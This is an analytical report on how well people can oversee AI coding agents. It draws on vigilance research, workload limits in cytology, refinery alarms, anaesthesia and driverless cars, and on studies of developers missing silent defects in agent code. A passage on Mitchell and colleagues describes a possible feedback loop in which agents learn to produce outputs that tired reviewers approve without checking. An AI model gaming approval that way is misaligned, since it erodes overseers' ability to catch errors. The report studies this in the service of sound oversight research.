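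Klein and Feltmate describe one test of this, in which people watched a stream of words for four-legged animals. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, which people could plausibly mistake for targets. Comparing responses to those words with responses to the targets showed that people had become stricter about what they called a target, but no less sensitive to the difference. A reanalysis of a different, large data set found evidence of lapses, in which people failed to respond at all, instead of the falling sensitivity that the earlier analysis had suggested.

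*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) extended the boredom account to rare targets. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, people reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. Those whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained the misses so well that prevalence added little to the explanation.

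The title somewhat overstates the evidence. Mind-wandering made people slower to answer that there was no target, but low prevalence made them faster, so mind-wandering can't fully explain the prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably also has a direct effect.

Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover the vigilance decrement. Employers therefore get conflicting advice, because a depleted overseer needs rest while a bored one needs more to do. Switching to a different task might help both.

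### Slips, experts and feedback

Some misses may be accidental key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people who press "no target" hundreds of times in a row sometimes press it again before they can stop themselves. When participants could correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. How much this helps seems to depend on the task, because Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching simulated luggage still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. An "undo" button would help a developer who approves a reversible command by reflex.

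Studies of radiologists seem to conflict. David Gur and colleagues (2003) varied prevalence between 2% and 28% in a laboratory and found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cases into a clinic's ordinary workload, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% in a test session where half the cases had cancer. Part of the explanation may be that Gur's team measured accuracy across all possible criteria for calling a case abnormal. This measure reflects how well readers can tell abnormal cases from normal ones, so it can stay the same even if readers start to require stronger evidence and miss more abnormal cases.

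Laboratory results may also exaggerate the effect for overseers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes broaden their idea of what counts as a target as real targets become rarer. A developer who rarely learns whether an approval was a mistake might therefore miss fewer errors than the laboratory studies imply, or even start rejecting harmless actions.

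### Reliable automation

In those experiments, nobody has checked the items beforehand. An overseer of automation usually has grounds to expect that an item is fine and can stop looking closely, which researchers call complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it. It appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, as when a developer writes a report while an agent runs, so it results more from how people divide their time than from idleness.

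It is partly sensible for overseers to look at a display less often when failures are rare. In the earlier formula for the best interval between looks, T = √(2c/k), if failures become a hundred times rarer, the expected loss *k* falls a hundredfold and the best interval becomes ten times longer. An overseer who follows the formula will then take ten times as long, on average, to notice a failure. To show that an overseer is complacent, a researcher would have to show that they look less often than this interval requires, and a missed failure alone isn't enough evidence.

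Lianne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate. These usually include watching for failures, which people do badly when little happens, and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, yet the operator's skills fade because the machine does the routine work. If the machine also makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check them properly as they happen. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

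Improving an AI agent can make its overseer worse at catching the errors that remain. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer in the table goes from missing 22% of errors to missing 51%. Fewer errors still get through, about 5 per 1,000 actions instead of about 22, but an employer who assumed the reviewer would still catch 78% would expect only about 2.

### Planted errors

Throughput can rise even as reviewers miss more errors. In Dewis and colleagues' experiment, people answered "no target" faster when targets were rare, so an employer counting items per hour would have seen a gain. Mutual information also changes little. At 1% prevalence, if a reviewer with a d′ of 3 raises their criterion for reporting an error from 1.50 to 3.03, the share of errors they miss rises from 7% to 51%, but the information they transmit falls only from 0.032 to 0.030 bits per item.

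An employer can measure the hit rate directly by planting errors. Many countries require airports to do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard have to retrain. Anthropic also planted its dangerous commands, but each tester saw only one, which is enough to estimate a hit rate for the group but not for any individual.

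Planted errors can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target, mixed with 50 extra displays that contained planted targets. People found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. The hit rate for that letter rose from 71% to 79%, while the rate for the other didn't rise significantly. When one of the letters was never planted, people got no better at finding it.

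People improved even without being told which displays had been tests, so Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to a change in how common people thought targets were. This effect makes planted errors good for safety but complicates using them to measure performance. Estimating one reviewer's hit rate to within 10 percentage points requires about 60 planted errors if the true rate is near 80%. At one planted error per 100 actions and ten seconds per action, that takes about 17 hours of reviewing. Planting errors more often would be quicker, but it would also make the reviewer more willing to flag actions, because errors would be more common. If tests raised the prevalence from 1% to 10%, the reviewer in the table would catch 78% of errors during the test and 49% in ordinary work.

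An employer would have to keep planted errors rare, measure false alarms on harmless actions, and choose errors that resemble the real ones. The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI agents, because their mistakes are more varied than two letters and an employer can't plant a kind of error it hasn't thought of. A reviewer who catches every planted command that deletes files may still miss a subtle change to how a program checks passwords.

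## What do existing numerical limits on human checkers rest on?

In some fields, a law or an industry standard sets a numerical limit on how much work one checker can be given. Air traffic control limits the number of aircraft per sector, and similar limits cover people who screen cervical smears, answer alarms in refineries and direct anaesthesia. Companies that run driverless cars choose their own ratio of staff to vehicles. A limit based on good evidence about when people start to miss errors could be a model for supervising AI agents.

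### A hundred slides a day

In a Pap test, a laboratory worker called a screener checks a slide of cervical cells for cancer or changes that may lead to it. Like most overseers, screeners see mostly normal items. US law limits each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work.

Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the workload limit for cytology screeners to a 1987 Wall Street Journal article about "Pap mills", where screeners had an incentive to rush. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the following year. Ann Moriarty, who chaired a committee of pathologists on the subject, told Paxton that officials had chosen the numbers "without any scientific backing". But she also considered workload limits one of the main reasons that quality had improved since 1988, when some screeners had quotas of over 200 slides a day,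 so even an arbitrary limit can help if it stops the worst practices.

The limit works out at 12.5 slides an hour, or just under five minutes each, so somebody who screens for four hours may examine at most 50. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1995), abnormal slides can take much longer to judge, and this rate assumes that about 5% of slides are abnormal. The regulators therefore allowed more time, 12 minutes a slide, for a test of screeners' skill in which up to 80% of the slides could be abnormal.

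The figure of 100 is supposed to be a ceiling. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) explains that each laboratory must set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it every six months. Robert Bredt, who helped oversee laboratory inspections, told Paxton that, by his estimate, 95% to 99% of screeners had the legal maximum as their personal limit. He had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners exceeding a limit, although he had found such cases himself with a calculator.

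Some states are stricter. California's limit was 80 when Paxton wrote. New York's is 80 for cervical slides, or up to 96 for screeners with a good record. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising it to 100.

### When a computer chooses what to look at

In 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a device that scans each slide and shows the screener the 22 small areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If all of them look normal, the screener can pass the slide without examining the rest. The FDA set the limit for this device at 200 slides a day, and later set a limit of 170 for a competing device.

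Laboratories disagreed about how to count slides that also needed a full examination, so in 2010 FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* gave a rule:

units = 0.5 × (selected areas only) + 1.5 × (selected areas and full examination) + 1 × (full examination only)

The total may not exceed 100 units. A screener who checks 100 slides with the device and fully examines 20 of them has used 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5 = 70.

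The original limit of 200 slides a day came from a trial with eight screeners. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* (Elsheikh, 2012) shows that the trial was weak evidence for the limit. The researchers got the fastest screener's average of 230 slides a day by scaling up 4.2 hours of daily screening to a full day. At the laboratory where screeners worked for 7.8 hours a day, the average was 109. The trial also left out the time that screeners normally spend checking patients' histories and entering results.

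A screener who reads 200 slides in eight hours has 144 seconds for each slide. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide and using the computer take 91 of those seconds. That leaves 53 seconds for 22 areas, or 2.4 seconds per area.

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested what happens when the same people speed up. Three screeners worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three weeks, and then aimed to go about 15% faster still for two weeks. Colleagues rechecked every slide. The table compares the first and last phases, and its second row applies the FDA's counting rule to the results.

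| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Units per day | 66 | 83 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Misses found on rechecking, as a share of abnormal slides | 3.8% | 7.0% |

Even at their fastest, the screeners were well below 100 units, but they reported fewer abnormal slides and seem to have missed more. They said afterwards that they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine a whole slide. In signal detection theory, this is called adopting a stricter criterion. Among the slides they reported as borderline, the share from women who tested positive for high-risk types of the virus that causes cervical cancer also rose from 48% to 59%, which suggests that the screeners were passing over less obvious cases.

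However, the evidence is thin. Misses rose from 11 slides to 21, which could be chance (P = 0.08). The figures for the last phase also don't agree. Elsheikh and colleagues list 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107, which is 9.7% rather than the reported 8.3%, while their counts for the three individual screeners add up to 267, or 8.6%. The fall from 10.4% may therefore be smaller than they report.

Elsheikh also describes a second study, which put three other screeners through the same phases with the rival device. Their workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, and the share they reported as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. Drawing on these two studies and earlier research, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended in 2011 that screeners using such devices average no more than 70 units a day, and several other professional societies endorsed this. The recommendation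 has better support than the legal limit, but the two direct tests behind it involved six people in total. Elsheikh acknowledges that others might have responded differently, and explains that most laboratories can't spare three or four screeners from normal duties for months.

Regulators applied the same counting rule to a newer device, which uses AI to select a gallery of cells for the screener to check. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* counts each slide as half a unit if the screener needs only the digital images, so the limit is again 200 such slides a day. In the trial, 12 screeners had median times of 46 to 148 seconds per slide, and the faster ones were about as accurate as the slower ones. The manufacturer's instructions, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), conclude that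 the device saves time without affecting accuracy.

But a comparison between different people can't show what happens when one person speeds up, because the fastest screeners may be the most skilled. The fastest screener caught 92% of abnormal slides and wrongly flagged 6% of normal ones, while the slowest caught 98% and wrongly flagged 27%. The trial also differed from an ordinary day's work, in that the screeners weren't working on it full time and 31% to 39% of the slides were abnormal. People are more likely to miss cancers when cancers are rare, so accuracy in the trial may overstate accuracy near the end of a day with 200 mostly normal slides.

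### Twelve alarms an hour

A refinery's automation raises alarms to report its own problems, so the usual measure of an operator's load is the number of alarms in a given time. The main guidance comes from EEMUA 191, which the equipment users' association EEMUA first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009. The current edition of EEMUA 191 is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

According to ABB, which makes control systems, EEMUA 191 recommends less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another manufacturer, puts the long-term maximum an operator can manage at 12 alarms an hour. The guidance also defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. The version reproduced by IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives the example of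 a flood that begins at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

Engineers often illustrate the danger of too many alarms with the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, describes staff facing a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. HSE's full investigation found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. If the alarms were split evenly, each operator received them at about 60 times the recommended maximum rate of 12 an hour.

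This was almost certainly too many, but a case so far above the limit can't show whether the limit should be 12, 30 or 60. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists problems besides the alarms, including a valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the plant running when it should have been shut down.

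Alarm rates were closer to the limit at an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, gives the usual rate as 300 to 400 alarms a day, with 8,500 during one incident. The usual rate is only 12.5 to 17 an hour for the whole control room, barely above the supposed maximum for one operator, so the number of alarms may not be why operators ignored them. Operators also learn to ignore alarms that don't require them to do anything, however slowly they arrive.

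Emerson explains that the numerical targets come largely from what worked for the companies on the committees that wrote the guidance. That experience may well be sound, but it isn't a measurement of how many alarms operators miss at each alarm rate.

A plant can also meet the target without making its operators' work easier. An average of 12 alarms an hour allows 288 a day, and a hundred of them could arrive in the same ten minutes. Removing alarms lowers the count, which helps if they were useless but not if they warned of something important. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean cutting alarms tenfold, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what is happening. HSE advises that every alarm should be useful to the operator and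 have a defined response. In a plant that follows this advice, the alarm count is a better measure of workload, because each alarm requires some work.

The same applies to an AI agent's permission requests. A company could cut them from forty an hour to four by letting the agent approve most of its own actions. The developer would get fewer interruptions, but just as many actions could go wrong.

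### Four operations at once

In the United States, an anaesthetist can direct several operations at once while a nurse anaesthetist or trainee stays with each patient. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays for this as "medical direction" only if the doctor directs no more than four operations at a time. The doctor must also examine each patient beforehand, take part in the most demanding stages, check on progress frequently and remain available for emergencies. The limit is a condition of payment rather than a finding about safety, and a doctor who exceeds it can still bill for "supervision" at a lower rate.

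Four operations may be manageable on average, but two patients can still need the doctor at the same time. Richard Epstein and Franklin Dexter (2012) used a year of records from one hospital to work out how often this would happen. If each anaesthetist had covered two rooms, overlapping critical stages would have left at least one without a doctor on 35% of days. With three rooms, this would have happened on 99% of days. The worst time was early morning, when the first operations of the day all start together.

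In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Michael Burns and colleagues (2022) examined whether staffing ratios affected patients. They matched similar patients from 578,815 operations at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017, and compared how often patients died within 30 days or had a major complication.

| Average number of operations the anaesthetist was covering | Patients who died or had a major complication |
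|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

The difference between the first and last rows is 0.69 percentage points, or about one extra patient in 145. This is the best evidence of its kind in any of these fields because it measures harm, covers many cases and compares several loads within the limit. The risk seems to rise gradually, with no sign of a safe range that ends at four, so any limit is a compromise between safety and the number of doctors available.

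However, nobody assigned the ratios at random. Anaesthetists may cover more rooms when the whole hospital is busy, and tired surgeons or a shortage of nurses could then cause some of the extra complications. Hospitals may also give an anaesthetist more rooms when they expect the operations to be easy, which would hide some of the harm. Burns and colleagues could adjust only for recorded differences. Something missing from the records could plausibly explain an effect of this size, although the effect is also about as large as one might expect if most operations go well without the anaesthetist's help.

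### Forty cars to one assistant

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, or fewer if some of the fleet was parked. This ratio reflects Waymo's staffing and isn't a limit that anyone set.

The assistants mostly answer requests that a car sends when its software is uncertain about something, such as whether a road is closed, rather than watching 43 cars at once. They can also suggest a path, but Waymo says that they don't steer and that the car can reject their suggestions. The ratio is possible because most cars need no help most of the time, as in the fan-out formula. For an assistant to be busy less than 70% of the time, each of the 43 cars could need at most about one minute of help an hour. But a car sends a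 request only when its software detects a difficulty, so the ratio isn't evidence that one person could notice mistakes that 43 cars didn't flag.

Cruise, a former competitor, published enough to estimate how busy its assistants were. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in 2023 that the cars were receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time, and the company reported one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. These figures imply that assistants were busy 30% to 80% of the time. That range is too wide to show whether Cruise had enough assistants.

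Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm. According to Waymo, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a sudden rise in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and contributed to congestion. A ratio of assistants to cars that works on an ordinary day can fail when one event affects the whole fleet. A software update could similarly affect all of a company's coding agents at once.

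Regulators have mostly let companies decide how many vehicles each remote worker handles. California's original rules for testing cars without a driver, which took effect in 2018, required companies to train remote operators, maintain a communication link and monitor each vehicle's status, but didn't set a maximum number of vehicles per person. Waymo's published crash rates compare well with those of human drivers, but they reflect the cars and the remote assistants together, so they can't show whether having fewer assistants would make the service less safe.

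### A duty without a number

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, notice when it malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

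These rules apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and usually wouldn't cover a developer's coding agents. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for most uses the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 contains only one number, which applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 doesn't limit how many decisions or systems one person may oversee, so the same two people could each confirm a thousand matches a day.

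A law that sets no numerical limit has some advantages. A company can't defend poor oversight by saying its staff stayed below the limit, and the law doesn't have to treat simple and difficult checks as equal. But such a law is harder to enforce. An inspector can check a slide limit by dividing slides by hours, whereas judging whether oversight was effective requires evidence of what the overseers caught and missed. Without that evidence, a company that gives one person 50 decisions an hour and a company that gives one person 500 can both claim to comply.

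## How well do people keep up with AI agents?

*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public. On average, each engineer at the company contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed its work.

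Most of this growth would be very recent if the company's figures are comparable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports second-quarter output per engineer at only 8 times the 2024 level, so it would have grown more than fivefold in three months. But the earlier figure counts lines of code merged by a typical engineer, whereas the filing gives an average, which a few people running huge numbers of agents could raise. Montoro also points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution.

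More code doesn't mean people get proportionally more done. Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, calculates that 8 times as much code implies at least a doubling of researchers' effective output if each line is as good and as concise as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. An overseer still has to deal with all the code, because padded code takes time to read even if it adds nothing.

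If the 45-fold figure is roughly right, engineers can't be reviewing code as they used to. Someone who reviewed code for 11 minutes a day in 2024 would need over eight hours to review 45 times as much at the same speed. Most engineers probably spent longer than 11 minutes, so they must now be reading faster, skipping some of the code or leaving it to software. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks every proposed change. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused past incidents on its chatbot's website.

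*When AI builds itself* warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this has already happened at Anthropic.

The number of agents has grown too. Batista (2026), in *Claude já lidera 26% da pesquisa de IA da Anthropic*, reports that about 30,000 Claude agents run at once inside Anthropic. The ratio of agents to staff, like Waymo's ratio of cars to assistants, would describe how the company works, not how many agents a person can check.

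### What people catch with one agent

The growing volume would matter less if people could quickly tell which pieces of code needed attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this with a single agent. They gave 36 people, all with at least basic knowledge of Python, six short programming tasks in which the agent wrote one function. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements, which the researchers call a silent defect.

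Participants had to run the check before handing over their work, but they knew it covered only basic functionality. They could also read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They caught and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Caught and fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
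| Attendance | dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | kept a machine's first listed reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | kept a person's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Tags | treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

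The share of defects caught varied ninefold between tasks, but people's confidence that their solution met all the requirements barely changed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. The time they spent didn't show which tasks were harder either. They averaged nearly nine minutes on the class times task, where only one person found the defect, and about six on the billing task.

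Dissanayake and colleagues explain results like these by distinguishing three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

People showed behavioural oversight, meaning they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and neither might a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

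Reviewers tested something relevant to the task's requirements in 40 cases. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 of these, recognised what it meant in 30, and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. An employer who recorded only whether reviewers did some checking of their own would have seen a rate of 92%, more than twice the rate at which they fixed defects.

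People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Comparing ratings between different people was much less useful. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch didn't distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and earlier workload research also found weak links between bodily signals and performance.

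People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. If three agents each handed over a similar task every 20 minutes, handling them would take 87% of a developer's time at 5.8 minutes a task and 162% at 10.8 minutes. The developer could keep up only by working at about the pace of the people who missed the defects. This comparison is rough, because the longer time includes fixing the defect as well as finding it.

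The figure of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. It might also be too high for ordinary work, because two thirds of the tasks contained a defect and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort, so developers might check their own company's billing system more carefully. The detection rate also rose with skill, from 17% of silent defects for the six beginners to 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced programmers.

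The experiment shows that a person can miss most of the errors even when supervising only one agent. Nobody supervised more than one at a time, so we can't tell from it how much worse people do with three.

### Shortcuts at work

In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of them very experienced, about how they supervise coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers' oversight took four forms: setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

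The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most looked at its reasoning only when something prompted them to. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the developers had divided the work into small tasks that agents finished quickly and people could check afterwards. This leaves less to supervise during the run but adds work beforehand. Some developers wrote detailed specifications or part of the code themselves before starting the agent. A measure that counted only permission requests or review time would miss this effort.

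Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A person reviewing the work therefore has to judge many choices that Claude made.

Several of the 17 developers found this difficult. One said their understanding of code they hadn't written was "very surface level", and had spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Corrections could add to the work, because an agent that fixes one problem may also change something elsewhere. If the agent needs two corrections, a developer who rereads everything after each one reviews the code three times. If each review takes 20 minutes, the interaction time in the fan-out formula is an hour, and nobody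 can know this when the agent starts.

The developers coped by taking shortcuts. One was to assume the agent had done what its plan described, so that a good plan counted as evidence of good code. Another was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Someone who relied on passing tests would have missed every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, because the defective code passed the check.

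Shortcuts can still be reasonable when the stakes are low. One of the developers approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Either developer's estimate of how many agents they could supervise would depend on which kind of work they had in mind.

Dhanorkar and colleagues chose people who used agents heavily at well-resourced companies. Twelve of the 17 worked for the researchers' employer, Microsoft. The interviews are good evidence that skilled people take these shortcuts, but they can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many errors they let through. Agents have also begun to work for longer without stopping, so small tasks and quick reviews may now be less typical.

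### Approvals and interruptions

Usage records cover far more people than interviews do and don't depend on memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervised Claude Code up to early 2026, when the default was still to approve each action by hand. A turn in this data lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

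| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could act without any manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users were about twice as likely to let Claude act without asking, but they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. It argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

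Other readings are also plausible. An agent that has to ask permission stops by itself, which gives the user less reason to interrupt. If experienced users give Claude longer tasks, each turn also gives them more chances to interrupt, so a user who interrupts twice as many turns may not interrupt more often per minute. The people who reach hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

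The records also don't show how many errors users missed. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these proportions apply to experienced users, they corrected Claude in about 3% of turns. That would be good if Claude needed correcting in 4% of turns, but poor if it needed correcting in 15%.

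Anthropic also analyzed software that other companies have built on Claude. By Claude's own classification, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. So people seem to check a smaller share of the actions when the work is harder. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may both attempt harder tasks and give agents more freedom.

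### Three tools, four agents, seven employees

People have proposed simple limits on the number of agents one person can supervise. A popular limit is three agents, which comes from a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers. The workers answered questions about AI tools and how productive they felt, so the survey didn't measure how many agents anyone could supervise.

The number of AI tools a person uses can differ from the number of agents they supervise. A developer with ten agents in one program is using one tool. Somebody who uses a chatbot, a translation service, an image generator and a meeting summariser is using four tools, but may not be supervising any agents.

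A random sample of 1,488 people can estimate a percentage to within about 2.5 points, but that percentage describes how people answered the question, which may not match how much they got done or how many errors they missed. Even if people with four tools feel less productive than people with three, the fourth tool may not be the cause. They may have more fragmented jobs, or employers who buy software that workers didn't ask for. Finding a limit would require giving the same people different numbers of tools and measuring their work. Employers can still take such a survey as a warning that adding tools may stop helping.

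Some developers who run agents in parallel say they can manage about four. These reports are more directly relevant because the developers are supervising agents. Most of the people Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran a similar number of sessions, three. But developers can only report problems they notice, such as feeling exhausted or losing track of a session, and not errors they never learned about. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were usually confident about code whose defects they had missed, so feeling in control of four agents is weak evidence that a developer is.

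The limit of seven comes from management, where "span of control" means the number of people who report directly to one manager. Applying it to agents assumes that an agent needs about as much supervision as an employee. But a manager can usually rely on an employee to remember last month's correction and ask colleagues for help, and doesn't read everything the employee writes. The amount of work is different too. An Anthropic engineer now produces as much code as 45 engineers did in 2024, more than six teams of seven.

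An experiment could test any of these numbers by having the same people supervise different numbers of agents, planting errors in the agents' work, and counting the errors caught and the correct items wrongly flagged. Reliably detecting a fall in the hit rate from 39% to 29% would take about 350 planted errors for each number of agents, about five times as many as Dissanayake and colleagues used in total. The researchers would also have to make the errors equally hard to catch for each number of agents, because hit rates on Dissanayake and colleagues' six tasks differed by much more than ten percentage points.

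### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

All these limits assume that a person's ability is fixed, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it declines because "oversight degrades the overseer".

One argument is that users can't keep up with AI agents because they have to pursue their own goals, follow a rapid stream of agent activity and judge whether each action is safe. They start approving requests out of habit, and as they leave more of the work to the agent, they get less practice at the reasoning they need to check it. Experts lose skills, and beginners may never acquire them. The argument extends Bainbridge's point that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails.

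Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to how companies train AI systems. If a company treats a user's approval as a sign of success, it may train its agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those outputs would make careful checking less likely, and the next round of approvals would be an even worse guide to quality. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop and don't measure it in any deployed system.

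*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* contains no new experiments, and much of the evidence it cites is indirect. One study it cites observed doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, but an observational study can't easily separate the effect of AI from other changes in a workplace. Another recorded the brain activity of people who wrote essays with an AI system, but somebody who asks AI to write an essay is delegating the work rather than checking it. People may lose skills when they delegate a task but lose fewer if they check the result carefully. To show that oversight itself erodes skills, researchers would have to compare people who check an agent's work with people who delegate the same work without checking it.

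*Looks Fine to Me* provides some evidence about short-term changes. People caught 50% of silent defects (12 of 24) in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 9% (1 of 11) if they had a task with correct code in between. One success may have been enough to make them relax. However, the second group contained only six people, and the reported figures are slightly inconsistent. The overall rate that Dissanayake and colleagues report for defects after a visible failure implies 14 caught, not 13. If the extra one belongs to the second group, that group's rate would double.

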